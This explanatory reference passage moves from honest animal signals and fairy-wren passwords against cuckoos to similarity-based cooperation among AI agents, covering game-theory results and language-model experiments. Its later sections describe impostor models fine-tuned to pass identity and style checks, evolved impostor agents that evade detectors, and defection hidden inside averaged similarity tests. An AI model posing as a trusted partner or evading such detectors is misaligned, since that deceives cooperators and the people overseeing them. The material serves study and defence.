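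Males well above the minimum quality exaggerate by about the same amount, so their signals also increase by β per unit of quality. Enlarging a signal slightly then raises *p* at a rate of 1/β and lowers the other term at a rate of *a* − *n*. The two rates are equal when *a* − *n* is 1/β, which is how far an honest male exaggerates.

Now suppose that a male copies the signal of a male one unit better than himself. Females overrate him by 1, but his signal is now 1/β + β beyond its best size instead of 1/β. The second term therefore falls by 1 + β²/2, which exceeds the gain of 1 from being overrated and leaves him worse off by β²/2.

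| Increase in best size per unit of quality, β | Honest male's exaggeration | Fitness an honest male keeps despite exaggerating | Fitness a male keeps if he copies one who is a unit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% | 88% |

The third column compares the honest male with a male that females rate equally but whose trait is the best size. The last column compares what the copier achieved with what he would have achieved by being honest.

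When a male's quality strongly affects the best size of the trait, honest males barely exaggerate it and faking is disastrous. When the effect is weak, honest males need huge signals, and faking is only slightly worse than signalling honestly. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that, before these tails became signals, the effect may have been weak for the peacock's tail and strong for the barn swallow's more modest one. These are hypotheses, since nobody has measured the effect in either species at that stage. The model also assumes that females perceive signals perfectly.

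### Is there a sharp line?

Indices and costly signals are hard to separate in the 2014 model because the same signal can be both. An ant queen's scent, which indicates her fertility, seems to be an example. *Costs and constraints conspire to produce honest signaling* (Holman, 2012) reports that juvenile hormone affected a queen's scent and her fertility in opposite directions, and that high doses killed her. She therefore could not use more of the hormone to advertise fertility she lacked. Holman concluded that both evolutionary constraints and the cost of dishonesty probably keep the scent honest.

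A signal is not necessarily an index just because an animal loses little by giving it. Amotz Zahavi's "handicap principle" holds that signals are honest because they are wasteful, but Penn and Számadó reject it as a general explanation in *The Handicap Principle* (2020). Later models have shown that honest animals may lose almost nothing by signalling, as long as an animal that lied would lose enough. An observer who sees only honest signals of this kind therefore cannot tell whether liars are incapable of faking them or would merely be worse off if they did.

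The distinction matters when a mimic's payoffs differ from those of the animals in which the signal evolved. Chicks usually beg honestly because begging uses energy, may attract predators and can take food from their siblings. A parasite chick has no siblings in the nest to harm, so it loses less by exaggerating. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* cites evidence that a single common cuckoo chick begs as effectively as a whole brood of reed warblers. Unlike harm to siblings, a physical limit on the voice would restrain the cuckoo as much as the warbler.

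### The fairy-wren's password

Superb fairy-wrens, which desert some cuckoo chicks, teach their young a call before they hatch. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) reported this discovery in *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens*. They recorded 15 nests continuously and heard females calling to their eggs. *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) reports that the females called about once every four minutes. After hatching, the chicks begged with a note from their mother's call, which differed between nests. The mother also uses this note when she asks her mate for food, which teaches it to him.

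Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing* reports that researchers swapped eggs across 22 nests to test whether fairy-wren chicks inherit the note in their calls. The chicks' calls matched their foster mothers' calls best and their genetic mothers' less well. The calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks were the least similar. When the researchers played recordings at nests, adults responded more to the calls of chicks from their own nest than to those of cuckoos or other fairy-wrens' chicks.

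Cuckoo embryos probably have too little time to learn the fairy-wren mother's call. *Forging a New Link* explains that she starts calling around day 10 of incubation, and that cuckoos hatch after 12 days and fairy-wrens after 15. So a cuckoo embryo hears the call for about two days, and a fairy-wren embryo for five. Yong instead reports that cuckoos lay when the clutch is about 12 days old, but such an egg would hatch long after the fairy-wrens. Playing the call to cuckoo embryos for five days would test whether lack of time is what prevents them from learning it.

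Genuine chicks do not always reproduce the note well. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, studied 125 females from eight species of fairy-wrens and their relatives, and compared mothers with their chicks at 86 nests. Two nests scored below 0.3 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chicks matched better if their mothers called slowly, but calling rate and the number of introductory notes together explained only 14% of the variation. Inherited differences might also account for the link with slow calling. Parents that accepted only close matches would neglect some of their own young.

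The cuckoos can get around the password too. According to Scientific American, fairy-wrens always detect one of their cuckoo species but catch the other only about 40% of the time, and chicks of that second species seem to try out different calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos from fairy-wren nests to those of buff-rumped thornbills, and the chicks' begging calls gradually became very like a young thornbill's. A chick that keeps the calls that bring food may not need to learn the password in the egg, as long as its hosts go on feeding it while it experiments.

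The egg swaps show why the fairy-wren's note is a password and not an index. The swapped chicks produced the right note even though they were unrelated to their foster mothers, because the note depends on hearing the call, regardless of kinship. Parents can use the note only because their own chicks usually hear the call for longer than cuckoo chicks do. It is physically possible for a cuckoo to copy the password by hatching later and hearing more of the call, but it would lose its head start over the host's chicks.

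The mother can help her chicks learn the password by repeating it more often. Kleindorfer and colleagues report that females call more when the threat from cuckoos rises, but that frequent calling makes predators more likely to find the nest.

The password also protects fairy-wrens from misimprinting on a cuckoo chick. The mother compares the chicks' calls with her own, which she knew before any of them hatched, so a cuckoo in her first nest cannot give her the wrong template.

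### A wider gap, but still a threshold

An index increases *d* because mimics cannot move their average cue close to that of genuine partners, so the best threshold depends less on how common mimics are. The receiver can still misread the cue. Suppose the two averages are four units apart, the cue has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the receiver's reading adds an independent error with standard deviation *e*. Then

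d = 4/√(1 + e²)

A receiver that rejects 5% of genuine partners will accept 1% of mimics if it reads the cue perfectly, 12% if *e* is 1 and 44% if *e* is 2. Averaging four independent readings halves *e*, which would reduce the 44% to 12%. Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs in every reading, such as a bias towards deep voices.

Hosts would benefit greatly from an index, a cue that cannot be faked, but eggs offer few opportunities for one. Shell colour need not show who laid an egg, since other birds can produce the same pigments. In Nigeria, brown babblers' eggs vary unusually widely in colour between clutches, and Redondo and colleagues note that Levaillant's cuckoos match this variation closely. Egg size can also be faked. Larger birds generally lay larger eggs, but common cuckoos lay remarkably small eggs for their size. An egg also has no behaviour that a host could test, whereas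 a chick has to beg. Even egg signatures are not indices, since a parasite can in principle copy any one of them.

At the egg stage, timing comes closest to an index, a cue that mimics cannot fake. Better colour mimicry does not protect an egg laid in a moorhen's nest before the moorhen has started to lay. But a parasite can avoid this test by waiting until the host has begun laying.

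## How do AI agents cooperate on the basis of similarity?

In *similarity-based cooperation*, an AI agent cooperates only if it measures its partner's policy to be close enough to its own. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, including how it treats a partner. An agent that could reliably measure this similarity would therefore learn something about what its partner was going to do. By contrast, a cuckoo's egg can match the colour of the host's eggs and still hatch a cuckoo, because the colour has no effect on what hatches.

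### The Prisoner's Dilemma with one extra number

Researchers usually study this in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each decide once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, use these payoffs, where G is any number above 1:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
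| Player cooperates | G | 0 |
| Player defects | G + 1 | 1 |

Cooperating gives the other player G, and defecting gives oneself 1. If one player cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the first earns (1 − p) + Gq on average. Because defecting adds 1 whatever the other player does, standard game theory predicts that both will defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn G if both cooperated.

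Earlier theorists made cooperation possible by letting each agent read the other's program. The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, cooperates if it is, and defects if not. But developers rarely reveal everything about an agent, and a neural network would have to take in another network at least as large as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues instead give the agents only a single number that measures how different their policies are. Each agent's developer submits a policy, and both policies receive the number before the agents choose whether to cooperate.

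In the simplest version, a policy is just an acceptance threshold. A player cooperates if the difference it perceives is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise. The perceived difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, so the gap is 1/4. The stricter player cooperates if 1/4 plus the noise is at most 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The more tolerant player cooperates if the same sum is at most 3/4, which happens half the time. If G is 3, the stricter player earns 2.25 and the more tolerant one earns 1.25.

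If one player's threshold is 1/2 and the other's is 3/4, either could earn more by matching the other. The stricter player would earn 2.5 by moving up to 3/4, and the more tolerant one would earn 2 by moving down to 1/2. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both always cooperate and earn 3. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

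### Why a stricter threshold backfires

Suppose one player lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − x while the other stays at 1. The perceived difference rises by *x* for both. The player that moved now cooperates less for two reasons, because its threshold is lower and because the other looks less similar, so its probability of cooperating falls to 1 − 2x. The other player's falls to 1 − x. For *x* up to 1/2, the player that moved earns

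2x + G(1 − x) = G − (G − 2)x

It loses by the move if G is above 2 and gains if G is below 2.

| New threshold | How often the player cooperates | How often the other cooperates | Player's payoff if G = 3 | Player's payoff if G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 | 1.55 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

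Being more tolerant than the other player does not help either. A player that raises its threshold above 1 still always cooperates, but the gap between the two players grows, so the other cooperates less.

A reed warbler can become stricter without changing how any egg looks or how the cuckoo behaves. In the game above, however, each player's threshold is the cue that the other player judges. An agent that becomes slightly stricter to exploit its partner also becomes slightly less similar to it, and the partner responds.

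This keeps cooperation stable once it exists but does not guarantee that it will arise. When G is at least 2, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is a pair of policies that always defect. For example, when G is 3, two players with thresholds of 0.3 would cooperate 30% of the time and earn 1.6 each, and neither could earn more by changing its policy alone.

More noise of the same kind makes no difference, because players can scale up their thresholds to match, but the shape of the noise matters. If it follows a bell curve, a very large error is always possible, so no pair of players cooperates all the time in equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with this noise and G at 2, the shared threshold can be no higher than the value at which the curve peaks, so each player cooperates at most half of the time. The same calculation with G at 3 gives a limit of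 about 96%.

### What similarity can and cannot achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues show how much cooperation a single number can support in other games by proving a *folk theorem*, the usual name for a result that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The proof constructs a pair of policies that play their parts in the outcome if the difference is 0 and punish each other if it is 1. It then chooses a measure that gives 0 for this pair and 1 for any other.

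The theorem permits many outcomes because it allows odd measures that few people would call measures of similarity. With G at 2, for example, it permits an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and earns 1.33, while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time and earns 2.33. The measure that supports this equilibrium rates the two players' policies as identical, but rates the always-cooperating player's policy as different from an exact copy of itself.

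A second theorem rules such cases out. It requires that no pair of policies look more alike than two copies, that the measure treat both players the same, and that a large difference reveal little about the other policy. The game must also be symmetric, with each player's action contributing separately to the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If some equilibrium is then at least as good for both players as any alternative, it gives them equal payoffs. The main idea of the proof is that a player doing worse than its partner could submit a copy of the partner's policy. In such an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore cooperate equally often.

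The restriction on the game matters because if two cooperating players also had to decide which of them would give way, similarity could get them to cooperate but leave that undecided.

### Can agents learn it?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find the equilibria above by trial and error. They used a harder version of the game, in which cooperating means producing outputs close to one complicated mathematical function and defecting means producing outputs close to another. The perceived difference was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. Each player scored −1 when both fully cooperated and −5 when both fully defected.

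In 26 runs, two networks started out random and took turns improving their responses to each other. None of the runs reached cooperation, and the average payoff was −5.26. A policy of cooperating only with similar agents does well against another policy of the same kind, but the best response to any other policy is to defect, so neither network in a random pair gains by starting to cooperate.

The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies, which taught it to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. After this preparation the networks cooperated almost completely, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full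 defection to full cooperation.

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that training agents only against copies and random policies may leave them too tolerant. The two are very easy to tell apart, like a host's own egg and a golf ball. An agent that has met nothing in between has not practiced against opponents trained to defect, and may cooperate with policies that are too different from its own.

Agents have since learned to cooperate without this kind of preparation, though in a different game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models against a varied set of partners. The agents played repeatedly, so each could respond to what its partner had done before, and their cooperation did not depend on similarity.

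### Telling language models how similar they are

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about game theory. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any help, recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) added a similarity score. They asked nine models to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with G at 2, and told each that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent had the same information. Each model answered ten times at each score.

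| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, reaches full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and stays there |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at a score of 80% (in 70% of cases), then not at all at higher scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Chooses more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

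GPT-4o is much older than the other models and was the only one that did not reliably defect without a score. Claude's sudden drop in cooperation seems to depend on the wording of the prompt. In later trials, where the prompt named a test as the source of the score, Claude's cooperation rose steadily and stayed high at scores of about 60% and above. The researchers chose mostly inexpensive models, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

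Wording affected other models too. When the prompt described the agents as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when the prompt mentioned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A mimic could easily exploit a host whose acceptance threshold shifted as readily as this.

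An earlier experiment had found that models changed how much they contributed to a shared pool when told that the other players were the same named model. This left open whether they were responding to similarity itself or to the idea of playing against themselves. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated the two possibilities in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy of themselves whose choices would match, which shows that the expected match in behaviour mattered rather than the partner's identity. The models differed widely in other ways, and the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on some model families.

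### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that accounts for much of what their models did. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes the other won't switch. In a *similarity equilibrium*, the player assumes the other will make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity between them, and otherwise won't switch. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would make the player better off on that assumption.

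If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and the only equilibria are the strategies that are best for both when both follow them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players defect and earn 1. A player that switches to cooperating gives up that 1, but with probability *b* the other switches too and gives it G. The switch is worthwhile if

bG > 1

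Suppose both players cooperate and earn G. A player that switches to defecting gains 1 but expects to lose the other's cooperation with probability *b*, an average loss of bG. Continuing to cooperate is again better if *b* is above 1/G. Mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium above this threshold, and mutual defection is the only one below it. If G is 2, the threshold is 1/2.

This fits the models that switched abruptly, since 60% was the first score above one-half that they received. The rule also predicts that the threshold falls to 20% if G is 5 and to 10% if G is 10. When the researchers raised G to these values, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 should change nothing, and it made no clear difference. Gemini switched most sharply at one-half when the researchers let it reason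 longest.

Some models may have switched later because they read the score differently. A score of 80% doesn't specify what the other agent does in the remaining 20% of cases. In most responses, the model assumed that the other agent would defect in those cases, as in the ordinary game. In a few, it assumed that the other agent would do the opposite of whatever it did itself. Under that second assumption, with a similarity of *s*, cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns s + 3(1 − s), so cooperation is better only if *s* is above 75%. One of Claude's responses at 80% made this comparison, with 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

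The rule predicts the models' choices less well with more players. In a three-player game with a shared pool, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that models are discouraged because two partners who are each 50% similar will both match a contribution only a quarter of the time. But their rule still sets the threshold for cooperating at 50% similarity in this game, because a player benefits from each partner's contribution whether or not the other contributes, so the models were evidently not following it.

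Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1, whereas a Nash equilibrium always exists if players may choose at random.

### Is it rational to cooperate with someone similar?

The calculation above treats a player's own choice as information about the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do this.

According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause. Neither player's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whether the other player cooperates or defects. The players' similarity may let an agent predict that both will defect, but it gives the agent no reason to cooperate.

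According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If two agents nearly always decide alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice it does, whether that is to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating is then better if their decisions match often enough.

Philosophers were having this dispute before language models existed, mostly over *Newcomb's problem*. One box contains a small sum. A very accurate predictor puts a large sum in a second, closed box only if it predicts that you will leave the first box alone. You then choose whether to take just the closed box or both. Taking both always adds the small sum, just as defecting always adds 1, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 pointed out that this closely resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma against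 a similar opponent.

Evidential theorists can point out that agents who reason their way do better against their own copies, earning G each where causal reasoners earn 1. Causal theorists reply that the defectors could never have earned G, because their opponents were going to defect anyway. They also object that evidence can mislead. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and a habit of waking up late. Evidential reasoning seems to recommend getting up early, even though this would do nothing for the heart. The usual answer is that someone who feels the urge to stay in bed already has evidence of the gene, and getting up gives them no further evidence about whether they have it.

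The link between two copies of a program is stronger than the one in the gene example, because the same computation produces both choices. A third view, *functional decision theory*, holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. This view also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but it gives less guidance about another agent that gave the same answers to 95% of a set of test questions.

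Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking what the developers should do. Submitting a stricter policy causes the other policy to receive a larger number and defect more often, so even a developer who accepts causal decision theory has a reason to submit an agent that cooperates with similar ones. In their experiments, Kundu and colleagues instead fixed the score before either model chose, so neither choice could change it. They accept that a causal theorist would defect there at any score, and they offer the similarity equilibrium as a description of how models behave, not as a standard of rationality.

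The models' written reasoning shows the same split. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini defected, reasoning that defecting was better whatever the other player did and that the other player would see this too. Claude reasoned the same way at 100%, but at 80% it calculated the evidential payoffs in some responses and cooperated. As scores rose, more responses, up to 96% in some cases, included the argument that similar players would reach the same decision. Hardly any mentioned the good of both players. Most of the models that cooperated did so because they expected to earn more. Written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what produced an answer, but here it agrees with how the models responded to changes in G.

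More capable models may be more inclined to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, argue that foundation models naturally use evidential reasoning. A language model predicts its own future actions as it predicts everything else, so it can be uncertain about what it will decide. While planning, it can treat a step towards cooperating as evidence that a similar partner will take the same step. Agents that planned this way reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Meulemans and colleagues call this solution an *embedded equilibrium*, because the agent models itself as part of the world it is predicting.

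These agents inferred similarity from a full record of earlier play, either with each other or with the same third parties, rather than receiving a score. This is closer to how agents might meet in practice, but it makes the cause of cooperation harder to isolate. Agents can learn much more about a partner from a record of play than how similar it is, which is why Kundu and colleagues gave their models only a numerical score.

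### What the score measures

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts what the other agent will do in the game at hand. To test whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires, expert-level exam questions and problems like Newcomb's. Two others were series of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent, so they were uninformative by design.

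The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated about as much when the score came from matching coin tosses as when it came from matching moral judgements. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the random scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored all the scores, random or not. People can make a similar mistake. In experiments, they were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday.

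The prompt partly explains this cooperation. After describing the coin tosses, it still stated that the other agent's "decision-making" was, for example, 90% similar, and defined this as how alike the two agents' reasoning was. A model that accepted this statement had a reason to cooperate even if it considered the coin tosses irrelevant. The prompt also included an instruction to think hard about how much the source mattered, so a careful reader should have noticed the conflict. The result shows that a false label can produce cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that models cannot tell a relevant test from an irrelevant one.

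The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones. The five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests. One kind of score was the share of questions to which two models gave the same answer. For the other kind, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, and rated how similar the partner was. Almost all scores of both kinds were between 62% and 99%. The exception was measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where the models' answers often differed.

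The models then played each other with these scores. Because G was 2, the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative choices.

| Source of the score | Cooperation with measured agreement | Cooperation with the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Personality questionnaire | 71% | 63% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

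The best of these rates compare well with those from other ways of getting language models to cooperate. Scores based on measured agreement about moral dilemmas did slightly better than letting a third party play on the models' behalf, but not as well as letting the models sign binding contracts.

In the bottom row, models whose answers rarely matched still judged each other to be similar, and cooperated on that basis. The low measured score is not necessarily a better guide than their ratings, since models that disagree about hard exam questions may still agree about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the ratings depended more on the model giving them than on the model being rated, so they contained little information about the partner.

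Cooperation was highest, at 80%, in the version where models rated each other only from their reasoning on the personality questionnaire. We would expect this rate if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated, even with GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini would then have been an unintentional impostor, since its partners rated it as similar, cooperated with it and earned nothing.

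## How tolerant should a similarity-based cooperator be towards possible impostors?

GPT-5.4 mini did not try to raise its similarity scores, but a developer may train a deliberate impostor to look as similar as possible. A cooperator's tolerance should depend on how common impostors are, how hard it is for them to look similar, and whether the similarity test covers the decision that matters.

The three-stage model below is this reference's own, not a published result. It combines Reeve's guard with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, where two cooperators each earn G.

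### Stage one: impostors that cannot adapt

Suppose a genuine partner always makes the same choice as the agent, while an impostor always defects. Accepting a partner means cooperating with it. Accepting a genuine partner earns the agent G instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, a gain of G − 1. Accepting an impostor earns it 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1.

If the agent cannot tell the two apart and a share *m* of those it meets are impostors, cooperating is better on average when (1 − m)(G − 1) is greater than *m*, or

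m < (G − 1)/G

If G is 3, cooperation is worthwhile as long as fewer than two-thirds of the agents are impostors. The limit is one-third if G is 1.5 and nine-tenths if G is 10.

This is the guard's break-even frequency with *B* = G − 1 and *C* = 1. If similarity carries some information, the agent should accept any partner whose probability of being an impostor is below (G − 1)/G. Suppose G is 3, 40% of agents are impostors and the separation *d* is 1. The best threshold then accepts 95% of genuine partners and 73% of impostors. With the same impostor frequency and separation, the best threshold for the earlier guard, which lost three times as much to a mimic as it gained from a genuine partner, accepted only 42% of genuine partners and 12% of mimics. The cooperator can be more tolerant because it loses twice as much by missing a genuine partner as by trusting an impostor.

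The calculation fails if partners do not mirror the agent's choice. If a partner would have cooperated anyway, accepting it earns G when defecting would have earned G + 1. The agent then loses 1 by cooperating with anyone, so no threshold is worth having. Partial mirroring gives intermediate results. If cooperating raises the chance that a genuine partner cooperates by *b*, accepting that partner gains bG − 1, and cooperation pays on average when

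m < 1 − 1/(bG)

When G is 3, the limit falls from 67% to 58% if *b* is 0.8 and to 33% if *b* is 0.5. It reaches zero when *b* is one-third.

### Stage two: impostors that pay to look similar

Impostors can respond to the threshold by moving closer to the cooperators. An impostor that makes no effort is at distance *D* from them, and each unit it moves closer lowers its payoff by *k*, perhaps because of extra training or worse performance elsewhere. If the cooperators accept it, it earns G + 1 instead of 1, a gain of G. Reaching a threshold *t* lowers its payoff by k(D − t), so the effort is worthwhile only if this is less than G. A threshold of D − G/k or less therefore deters it.

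Let *G* and *D* both be 3, and let the distances between genuine partners be spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each pair of agents receives one shared reading of the distance between them, and all cooperators use the same threshold, so two genuine partners always mirror each other's choice. The model is used to find the threshold that cooperators should adopt as a group, not to test whether one of them could gain by departing from it.

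If *k* is 2, the deterring threshold is 1.5, which keeps 75% of genuine partners and gives an average gain per encounter of 0.75 × 2 × (1 − m). Accepting everyone up to a distance of 2 keeps all the genuine partners but also lets in every impostor, for an average gain of 2(1 − m) − m. The deterring threshold gives the higher average gain if more than a third of agents are impostors.

| Loss to an impostor per unit of distance, k | Deterring threshold | Genuine partners kept | Strictness pays if the share of impostors is above |
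|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 or less | None above zero | – | – |

If *k* is 1 or less, no positive threshold deters impostors, so the cooperators should accept everyone up to a distance of 2 if fewer than two-thirds of agents are impostors, and otherwise accept no one. Easier imitation can therefore justify more tolerance, much as near-perfect mimicry did for the guard when mimics were rare.

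Moderate strictness doesn't help in this example. With *k* at 2, a threshold of 1.8 turns away a tenth of genuine partners, but every impostor still finds it worthwhile to get in. The best threshold therefore jumps from 2 to 1.5 as impostors become more common. If impostors differ, it moves in smaller steps. Suppose *k* is 2 for half of them and 1.2 for the rest. The best threshold is then 2 if impostors make up less than half of all agents, 1.5 if they make up between half and two-thirds, and 0.5 above that.

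Genuine agents might also change themselves to look more typical. With *k* at 2 and a threshold of 1.5, the most unusual quarter would each give up as much as 1 to gain a partnership worth 2. The strict threshold would then exclude none of them, but they would bear its burden. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved a similar general result for institutions such as lenders, whose applicants can change how they look on paper. If a lender improves its accuracy by raising its threshold against gaming, the average effort that deserving applicants need to qualify always rises. The burden can also fall more heavily on groups already at a disadvantage.

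### How hard is it to look similar?

No published experiment seems to have trained or prompted an agent to look similar to a cooperator and then exploit it in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues gave their models invented or measured similarity scores, but no agent in the main experiments tried to influence its score. They warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fake similarity signals. Related experiments give some idea of *k*.

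The closest study is *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), which fine-tuned weak language models to pass as stronger ones. It tested the models with three methods customers can use to check which model they are paying for. One asks questions designed to reveal a model's identity, one classifies its writing style, and one compares its answers statistically with those of the genuine model. The table shows how often each weak model passed before and after tuning.

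| Weak model and the model it imitated | Identity questions | Style classifier | Statistical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

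The identity questions were the easiest check to pass when the two models came from the same family. Across families, they were almost impossible to pass, and the style classifier was the easiest check to fool. *k* therefore depends on the test as much as on the impostor. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified single layer of a network, that a small adjustment cannot reproduce a larger model on every input. The adjustment can come close if the questions are narrow or the classifier is simple.

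Tuning the weak models to look like a stronger one did not make them more capable. The Gemma model scored 37.9% on a general-knowledge exam before tuning and 38.1% after, while the model it imitated scored 58.7%. An impostor could likewise match a cooperator's style without being willing to cooperate. But these were small models from 2024, and the auditor judging them had no stake in a game.

Imitation may also need little data. In *IMPersona* (2025), language models imitated the writing of particular people. The best fine-tuned system passed as the person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best system that used only prompting. Fine-tuning on 500 examples was enough to do better than prompting.

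For writing style, *k* can be close to zero, because a model sometimes imitates another without anyone intending it. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers that might secretly swap in a cheaper model partway through a conversation. The substitute picked up the style of the earlier replies. After such a swap, a classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek posing as Claude Sonnet fell from 97% to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, it fell from 87% to 54%.

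*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports an experiment in which impostors evolved to evade detectors. Four language-model agents discussed chess moves and voted on them, while one agent tried to steer the team towards bad moves. The researchers evolved 240 strategies for this agent, selecting those that did more damage and evaded detectors trained on earlier strategies. A simple detector based on word patterns scored 0.99 out of 1 on the first 178 strategies, but 0.02 on the 62 that had evolved to evade it. The experiment shows how quickly a fixed test can become useless, although its impostors had to seem honest rather than similar to any one agent.

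### Stage three: what an average can hide

A similarity score is often an average over many test situations. If an impostor's policy differs from a cooperator's only in situations that carry 1% of the test's weight, its measured distance from the cooperator is at most 1% of the maximum, even if it defects in all of them.

If the greatest distance in the stage-two example is 3, this impostor is at most 0.03 from the cooperators, and it has given up nothing to get that close. A threshold below 0.03 would exclude it, along with more than 98% of genuine partners.

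Averaging the difference between agents over many situations does little harm if the test gives each situation the same weight it has in the agents' payoffs. In the neural-network experiments of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the measured difference and the payoffs were averages over the same inputs. An agent that defected on 1% of them would have looked almost identical to a cooperator, but would also have gained only about 1% as much as a full defector. Averaging is dangerous when a situation that is rare in the test is common or important in use.

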